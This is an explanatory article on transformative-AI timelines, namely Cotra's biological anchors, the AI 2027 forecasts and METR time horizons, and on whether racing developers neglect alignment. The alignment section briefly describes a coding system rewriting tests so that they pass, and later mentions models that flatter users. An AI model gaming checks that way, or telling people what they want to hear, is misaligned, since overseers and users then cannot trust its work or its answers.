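# Timelines to Transformative AI and Whether Competing Developers Neglect Alignment

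## What is being forecast, and why competition might lead developers to neglect alignment

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree widely about when it might arrive. Their estimates, called timelines, are best stated as probability distributions over the date of some milestone. Several companies are competing to train the most capable AI systems, and many researchers worry that competition will lead the companies to skimp on alignment, the work of making a system do what its developers and users intend. Developers have until transformative AI arrives to do that work, and how they use the time may depend on how close behind they think their rivals are.

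### The milestones

The grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy brought the term "transformative AI" into use. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described three kinds of system that would probably qualify. The first could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that transforms society. The second could do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs, or that account for more than half of its total wages, at about the cost of human workers. The third would itself be the technology that transforms society, as automated surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. A system that read the scientific literature and designed experiments well enough to bring about a second industrial revolution would count, even if it were useless at most ordinary jobs.

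Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, such as a single system able to do the desk work of an accountant, a patent lawyer and a structural engineer. Definitions differ on how well it must do that work. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and surveys of AI researchers use their own standards.

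Even when forecasters agree on what counts as transformative AI, their dates can refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects jobs or security. A computer scientist forecasting the capability and an economist forecasting its effect on jobs can give dates many years apart and both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electrification came two to four decades after adoption. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Open Philanthropy has also used the date to mean the point when the impact becomes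 more or less certain to follow. The industrial revolution may have reached that point by 1810, when most of its effects still lay ahead.

### How to read a timeline

In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within four years, a 50% chance within fifteen and a 90% chance within seventy. The median is fifteen years, so the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to arrive before then as after, not that it will arrive in that year. The distribution is lopsided because AGI could arrive very far in the future but not in the past. Two forecasters may share a median but disagree about the 10% date, which may matter more to anyone deciding how soon safety measures must be ready.

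Some forecasters also allow that the milestone may never come, and a headline median depends on whether they include that possibility. If a forecaster gives "never" a 20% chance, the median date among futures in which the milestone does come is the date by which its overall probability reaches only 40%. Forecasters can also be more confident in a lower bound than in a higher one. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within a fixed period at 10% or more and called that view moderately robust, but said he was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%.

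Most timelines are also conditional. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue roughly as they are now, but note that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could change that. Another common condition is that nobody deliberately slows development. For example, a forecaster might see a 50% chance of AGI within ten years without a slowdown, a 10% chance if governments or companies slow down, and a 30% chance that they do. The unconditional chance is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Quoting the 50% figure as an unconditional prediction assumes that developers will not restrain themselves, which is what people dispute when they ask whether competition leads developers to neglect alignment.

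### Alignment and what it costs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a system aligned if it acts as its users or designers intend. The difficulty is getting it to do so when nobody is checking. A coding system told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests, which would satisfy the instruction as written but defeat its purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classifies this failure as specification gaming.

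The alignment tax is the extra money, time or computing power that an aligned system requires compared with an unaligned one, or the performance it loses. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes, one with no tax, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and one with the maximum tax, where the aligned system has lost all its performance. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

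- A performance tax is a loss of ability, which Leike converts into computing power. If the aligned model must write two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model, it uses twice the computation, and the tax is 100%.
- A development tax is the staff, computation and human feedback that alignment consumes. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
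- A time-to-deployment tax is delay. The alignment training for GPT-3 took about nine months, and OpenAI later cut the process to about three by reusing data and code.

The tax can also be negative. In one comparison, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### The neglect argument

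Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the fullest early account of why competing developers might do too little. Reduced to its premises and narrowed to alignment, the argument runs:

1. Alignment work costs time or computing power that a developer could have spent on capability.
2. Arriving first pays.
3. The harm from a failure falls partly on others.
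4. No binding agreement holds rivals back.
5. Therefore each developer does less alignment work than all of them would jointly choose.

The second premise rests on the familiar commercial advantages of being first. The first company to market can lock in customers, buy up scarce chips and hire scarce researchers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that standard investment theory recommends delaying a costly, irreversible step that may fail, but argues that fear of a rival getting there first overrides this advice.

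Companies in most industries are tempted to put speed ahead of safety, yet safety does not collapse. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies, for example, do not race to the bottom because customers, courts and regulators make them bear more of the cost of failure. All of these pressures look weaker in AI. Neither buyers nor regulators can easily judge how safe a complex model is. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has reason to give too little weight to a disaster whose damages would exceed that amount.

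In a story from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on game theory, a firm named NovaMind is about to launch a system to run power grids and logistics, and its competitor Chronos AI is weeks from releasing a similar one. Each must decide whether to finish its alignment work or rush, without knowing what the other will choose. The payoffs below, with NovaMind's listed first, come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to represent the case for racing before rejecting it. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

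| | Chronos finishes alignment work | Chronos rushes |
|---|---|---|
| NovaMind finishes alignment work | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| NovaMind rushes | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Chronos finishes its alignment work, NovaMind gets a payoff of 4 by rushing and 3 by finishing. If Chronos rushes, NovaMind gets 2 by rushing and 0 by finishing. Rushing is better for NovaMind either way, and Chronos faces the same choice. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both rush and get 2 when they could each have had 3 by finishing.

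Trusting Chronos more would not give NovaMind a reason to finish its own alignment work. Let *p* be the probability NovaMind assigns to Chronos finishing. Finishing is then worth 3*p* to NovaMind and rushing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so finishing is worth more only if *p* exceeds 2, which is impossible. The payoffs have to change. Askell and colleagues list what would help besides trust: a larger gain when both firms are careful, a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone, a smaller prize for a firm that rushes alone, and a worse outcome when both rush.

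The table leaves out the public. Even if both firms kept to the careful option, they might do less alignment work than outsiders would want, because part of the harm would fall on people who have no say in either firm's decision. Neglect can also be unintentional. As Askell and colleagues point out, a company may fail to foresee what a small safety effort will lead to.

### Which premise the critics deny

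Some critics reject the first premise and hold that alignment pays for itself, as the preference for InstructGPT suggests. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and those competitors became more widely used. Leike cautions that the products also differed in other ways, but he thinks even a 10% loss in performance from alignment could be prohibitive where customers can switch easily.

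Others doubt that being first is such a large advantage. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues concede that late entrants may often do better, and say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic cases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals can steal a leading model or train their own on its outputs, so a lead may be too brief to secure lasting dominance.

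Objections to the third premise are the most varied. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, expects developers to fear the backlash from an AI accident comparable to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also notes that liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can keep competition from reducing safety.

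The effect of shared danger on the game depends on which payoffs it changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1, and rushing still beats holding back by exactly one point whatever the value of *p*. Katzke and Futerman change more in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns the United States and China rather than companies. They argue that a race to superintelligence would also endanger the winner, through war or loss of control, so they give each side 10 for joint restraint and 2 for racing alone. A side that holds back alone gets 0, and both get 1 if both race. Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above one in nine. Joint racing is still an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one holding back, but a modest amount of trust is enough to escape it. This seems the most important disagreement about the argument, and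 it depends on how dangerous a hurried system would be to the people who built it, which nobody has measured.

Some critics of the fourth premise, including Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), think restraint can hold without a treaty or statute. In their formal model, though, restraint survives only when the risk is high enough, and hidden progress makes it harder to sustain. An expert in the 272-person study proposed a mutual insurance company through which developers would police one another. The American nuclear industry has a similar institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice, but Askell and colleagues suspect that it works because a government regulator with real penalties backs it. There is no such regulator between countries, a difficulty that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses.

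### Skipping, deferring and doing the part that sells

Developers can neglect alignment in several ways, which leave different kinds of evidence. A developer that skips alignment work releases a system with gaps it knows about and never goes back to address them.

Deferring alignment work is easier to defend, because a developer may argue that today's models are too weak to teach much about tomorrow's, and that more capable ones will be able to do alignment research themselves. A high alignment tax (the added cost of making a system aligned) that would ruin a product could be tolerable for models doing this research. In Leike's example, automated alignment work that would cost 1% of a new system's development budget before the tax costs only 11% with a tax of 1,000%. But if alignment falls behind capability, somebody has to slow capability down, which Leike expects to be a very hard coordination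 problem. A plan to defer therefore depends on the developer's ability to stop if the later alignment work is late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that testing has little value if a developer cannot act on a bad result.

A developer can also do only the alignment work that improves the product. Training a model to follow instructions pleases customers immediately, but few people care whether anyone has tested how it behaves when unobserved, so that testing gets funded only if someone values it for other reasons. Market pressure can even work against alignment. Another expert in the 272-person study named competition as a major reason that models tell users what they want to hear. A company might therefore spend more on alignment every year and still neglect the work that matters most for catastrophic risk, so a rising budget is weak evidence against the claim that competition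 leads to neglect.

### Three ways the date matters

The most obvious link between timelines and neglect is that shorter timelines leave less time for alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Some methods need more time than others. According to AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, training systems to hold human values is probably slower to get working than other proposals. But if alignment research depends on having advanced models to study, several early years may yield less than one year spent with systems close to the dangerous level. The length of that late stage could then matter more than when it begins.

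Many short timelines are based on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research, which would also make a month's lead more valuable. If research ran five times as fast as now, a one-month lead would equal five months of progress at today's pace, and cancelling a month of safety testing would be more tempting. But Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead over second place grows, so it might use some of that lead to work on alignment if it knew the lead was real.

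Finally, if transformative AI arrives later, there is more time for legislation and public deliberation, which are slow. Firms that deal with one another for years also have more reason to keep their word than firms facing a single decisive contest. But more companies may reach the frontier in the meantime, and close competitors make restraint harder. If transformative AI arrives early, there could be only two or three leading firms, which might agree among themselves but would have little time to do so.

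These effects can oppose each other, and the dates depend partly on what developers do. A company that moves researchers and computing power from alignment to capability brings the milestone closer. Its rivals then see less time left and have a reason to do the same.

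## Biological anchors: a forecast from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report forecasting when transformative AI might be developed. She asked how much computation a developer would need to train a transformative model, and in what year somebody could first afford it. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that this approach treats computing power as a key bottleneck to progress. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky called Cotra's forecast the one he found most informative.

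Cotra measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took around 10²³ FLOP. Cotra's calculation has four inputs: the FLOP that training would require with 2020 algorithms, the rate at which better algorithms reduce that number, the price of computation, and the most anyone will spend on a single training run.

### How much computation would it take?

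Nobody knows the first number, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. The lifetime anchor is the simplest. She put the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a person takes a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Machine learning needs much more experience than people do (a human would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text), so she multiplied this total by 1,000.

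For the evolution anchor, she estimated the total computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons. She assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose brain performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ individuals were alive at any time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains, so the model would need only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra doubted this because mice have genomes of nearly the same size. By the same logic, a mouse-scale model that learns new video games quickly would have cost about $2.25 million to train, but researchers had tried to build such fast learners without success.

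The other three anchors are versions of one calculation about neural networks, and together they carry most of the weight:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *N*

Here *F* is the computation the model uses per second when running at human speed. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. *N* is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model and comes to about 22 trillion for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. *H* is the effective horizon, which is how long the model must run at human speed before it gets feedback. It is about a second for predicting the next word but could be months for learning a difficult new skill from scratch. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. (In later forecasts, "time horizon" means the length of task a finished model can complete.) With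 a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to Cotra's median of 10³¹ for the short-horizon anchor.

| Anchor | Main assumption | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training resembles one childhood, with a large penalty | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Very few parameters, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
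| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training needs more than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime figure is ten times higher than the arithmetic above gives because Cotra also gave less weight to amounts of computing power that companies could already afford. AlphaStar, a system that plays the game StarCraft, had used about 10²³ FLOP and was not transformative. She reasoned that if a few hundred times more were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have paid for it already.

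The weights are her judgments. She thought it 80% likely that the long-horizon amount or less would suffice, but could see how someone else might put the probability at one in three. When presenting the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the specific estimates were still changing.

### From FLOP to a year

The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Its date can be worked out by hand using round figures close to Cotra's. Suppose that in 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the most expensive training run costs $1 billion, and that both numbers double every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2.5 years, starting in 2020, so by 2025 it has fallen from 3 × 10³⁴ to 7.5 × 10³³ FLOP.

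| | 2025 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $16 billion | $256 billion |
| FLOP a developer can afford | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 × 10³¹ |
| FLOP required | 7.5 × 10³³ | 4.7 × 10³² | 2.9 × 10³¹ |

In 2025, the computing power required is about 19 million times what a developer can afford, a gap of 24 doublings. The three trends together provide three doublings every 2.5 years, so the gap closes in about 20 years, with spending still below Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the leading economy's GDP. With the same inputs, the short-horizon anchor gives a date of around 2035, and the long-horizon anchor gives a date in the late 2050s, after spending has reached the ceiling.

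Forecasters can also hold the compute requirement fixed and count better algorithms as additional compute. A run of 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2045, using algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient as those of 2020, would be equivalent to nearly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. They call this adjusted quantity effective compute.

Cotra ran the calculation on whole probability distributions and combined them in a weighted average. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled the result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median of about 2050. *Biological Anchors*, blogger Scott Alexander's discussion of the report on Astral Codex Ten, gives her forecast as a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. The remaining probability includes the 10% she assigned to "none of these", which she counted as no transformative AI this century. She did not try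 to model events that might halt normal progress, so the forecast does not account for a deliberate slowdown.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra's own timeline had shortened, to a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The new median was about 2040.

Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She had originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce systems that could automate the rest of science. In her simplified example, if human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. One commenter doubted that the speed-up would be so large,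 since experiments need computing power as well as researchers.

The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long horizons mainly because she expected a transformative model to need to learn new skills efficiently, and training that ability seemed to require a lot of computing power. A model that only has to write code and run machine learning experiments may not need that ability. Progress on some benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters predicted.

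The Chinchilla study of 2022, which examined how best to divide computation between a larger model and more training data, pushed her toward a later forecast. She had assumed that data needs grow more slowly than the number of parameters, but Chinchilla's results implied that they grow in proportion. Training a model about as large as a brain would then take more computation than she had estimated. A commenter on the *Two-year update* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that animals cannot easily get more data without living longer, so evolution may have made brains larger than a model with ample data needs to be. Whether the finding makes the forecast later or earlier therefore depends on how good a guide the brain is to the size of the model.

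### Whether biology constrains the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, rejected the biological anchors method in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works", and expected AI earlier than Cotra did. He argued that the computation performed by brains or by evolution does not determine what engineers will need, because engineers may find a procedure unlike either. Nobody could build an airplane in 1900, and many people could by 1920, mostly because they knew more. Yudkowsky also expected people to look harder for a new approach if the current one would not succeed until the 2050s.

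He also complained, in Alexander's retelling, that people keep producing biological estimates that put AI about 30 years away, and will still be producing them shortly before it arrives. Open Philanthropy's side answers that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050, so the predicted date does not simply move later as time passes.

Karnofsky gave a different defense in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful for limiting the range of plausible dates. For example, if the long-horizon amount of computing power would probably be enough, then transformative AI will probably be feasible by the time developers can afford that amount, or sooner if someone has a better idea.

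This answers Yudkowsky's point about new procedures, but it makes the forecast less useful for planning safety work, because a soft upper limit in the 2050s is compatible with arrival in 2030. The limit also depends on the trends continuing. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that hardware prices will fall more slowly than she assumed, which would move the dates later.

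### How the inputs have fared

Halfway through the 2020s the median looked late to many forecasters, and most of the error came from one input. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, uses a comparison that John Crox published in 2025. Crox checked the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had updated her model in 2023, against Epoch AI's estimates from more recent data. Both had come close on spending and on the price of computation, though they had ignored the lengthening of training runs. But they had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch's figure was 3.0. Effective compute was therefore growing about 10.7-fold a year, when they had expected 3.6-fold. (The hand calculation above implies only 2.3-fold, because it begins after the steep early rise in spending that Cotra expected.)

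Cotra's spending assumption was nearly right, which was harder to achieve than it may now seem. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares several of her assumptions with the forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion by 2025.

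Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithmic progress less than her other inputs. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about 2.5 years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but had no transformative model to work toward. Epoch's figure implies a halving every seven or eight months. That adjustment accounts for less than a third of the gap between her estimate and Epoch's on a logarithmic scale, so even the unadjusted figure would have been much too slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured pace can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

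Changing only one input in the hand calculation, to Epoch's 3.0, moves the medium-horizon date from 2045 to about 2033. If effective compute as a whole grows 10.7-fold a year from 2025, the date is 2030. Crox got the same date when he reran Davidson's model with Epoch's numbers. Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. A thousandfold error in the compute requirement shifts the date by about eight years if effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year, but by about three years if it grows 10.7-fold.

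This partly supports Yudkowsky, because the input that failed, "better algorithms", is the one that has to cover whatever people learn about building AI. But so far people have made steady gains within deep learning, without the change of approach he expected, and Cotra's method can account for steady gains once they are measured properly.

The anchors themselves are much harder to check. Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, since models already handle tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. That seems premature, because the anchor concerns how models train, and Cotra allowed that skills learned from quick feedback might carry over to long tasks. With the hand calculation's figure for 2025 and efficiency tripling every year since 2020, the largest training run would be equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, which is still only a hundredth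 of the short-horizon median.

A wider distribution would have made the mistake matter less. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized Cotra for using single values for the halving times of prices and algorithms, so that the final dates did not reflect her uncertainty about them. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* makes the same criticism, although its author expected the correction to push the dates later. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as the median forecast that Alexander describes as current in 2026. Sarma and colleagues place the central estimates of compute-based models in the 2030s.

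Cotra also left out the possibility that AI would speed up research into better algorithms. Davidson added it in 2023, and the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

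## AI 2027 and its revisions: a forecast from AI speeding up its own development

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, builds its forecasts around the feedback that Cotra left out. It estimates when AI will take over the programming at a leading AI company and how much that will speed up the company's research. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional American company named OpenBrain. AI overtakes OpenBrain's programmers in early 2027 and its researchers a few months later, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project chose a story somewhat faster than its median forecasts, and has since moved those medians both earlier and later.

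Three milestones recur in their work:

- An automated coder is AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's researchers also call this AGI.

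The time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI is the takeoff period.

### Measuring capability in hours of human work

To forecast an automated coder, the project needed a scale that covers both today's models and much better ones. Models soon reach the top score on ordinary benchmarks, so METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, instead measured the length of each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of mostly software tasks. The easiest are 66 single steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

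METR then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

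A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a *k* of about 0.58. The model would then succeed on about 72% of one-hour tasks and 39% of ten-hour tasks, so users could not rely on it to complete an afternoon's work.

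METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, though a later correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. Researchers at the AI Futures Project use doubling times of four to four and a half months, and a four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year.

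METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate *h*, it needs many tasks about as long as *h* or longer, including some that the model fails. Tasks that take a person several days are expensive to create and time, so METR has few of them. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was already above 20 hours, though METR thought that figure was probably noise. In May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

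A model's horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times higher on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times lower on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies.

### From a horizon to a date

The next step is to decide how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was an 80% horizon of three years of human work, which he later cut to one year.

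A rough version of the calculation starts from Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon was about four hours in early 2026. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, so the horizon must double nine times. At four months per doubling, that would take three years, until spring 2029. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the nine doublings would take two years, until spring 2028. Requiring three years of work instead of one would delay the 2029 date by about six months.

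The project's own model is more elaborate because it lets the pace of progress change. It relates the horizon to effective compute, then simulates how quickly a leading company reaches the amount needed for an automated coder. As AI takes over more of the coding, algorithms improve faster and the company reaches that amount sooner.

Once the automated coder exists, the scarce skill is research taste, the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from the results. In the simulation, AI's taste improves with effective compute, and better taste yields more progress from each experiment. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Since August 2026, the simulation has also required the company to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

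### The dispute over the accelerating curve

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed attack on the original forecast, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected that the forecast gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, without a good argument for that shape or a good match to METR's historical data. Many curves fit so few data points, and their predictions diverge widely.

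He also showed that the starting point hardly matters on the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months, whatever it is today. The table shows the time to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours from two very different starting points.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
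|---|---|---|
| One hour | 49 months | 31 months |
| One second | 103 months | 41 months |

On the accelerating curve, a model that can only do one-second tasks is just ten months behind one that can do hour-long tasks. Choosing this curve determines most of the forecast before the forecaster looks at any measurements.

Eli Lifland, who had worked on the timelines model, replied for the team. He accepted several of the criticisms and made corrections, but defended the model's assumption that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would accelerate. He argued that people can continue a project almost indefinitely, so an AI that matched them at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. He also argued that longer tasks may add fewer new difficulties. Someone who can manage a six-month project probably has most of the skills for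 a one-year project, whereas going from a one-minute task to a one-day task requires planning and recovering from mistakes.

These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but they do not establish when it starts or support 10% over any other number. The April 2025 model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, but Lifland had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 the project's researchers accepted part of the criticism, listing two "huge weaknesses" of the method: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and disagreements about acceleration lead to vastly different predictions.

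### Later, then earlier

In December 2025 the project replaced its model, and its forecasts moved later. The main cause was a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it has fully automated coding. With a smaller speedup, the simulated company takes longer to reach the automated coder.

The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), moved the forecast earlier for four reasons. The team switched to METR's updated horizon measurements, added newly tested models and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he required, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That last change was a judgment about one model, and at the new doubling time it alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

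| Revision | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | Less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using coding uplift and revenue |

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods that do not need a horizon requirement. It gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for an automated coder. The excess over 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of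 May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it also lets AI speed up the growth of effective compute.

The evidence for the inputs is weak. METR had measured uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, though it believed its study underestimated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In two surveys seven months apart, the typical uplift reported by Anthropic's employees rose from 1.25 to 4. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the framing of the questions was a problem, and people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. Kokotajlo answered that a constant bias would not change the growth rate much. But the first of the two surveys covered 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, so the two groups may not be comparable.

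The other new method projects the leading AI company's revenue and guesses how much the company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

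Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. The methods are less independent than they look, because the same few people chose the inputs. In a footnote to its August post, the AI Futures Project admits that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. One reader raised a more basic objection to the uplift method, that however much AI speeds up a programmer, the speed-up does not show that the AI could work without one.

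Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance by April 2030. The authors also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they had previously left ambiguous.

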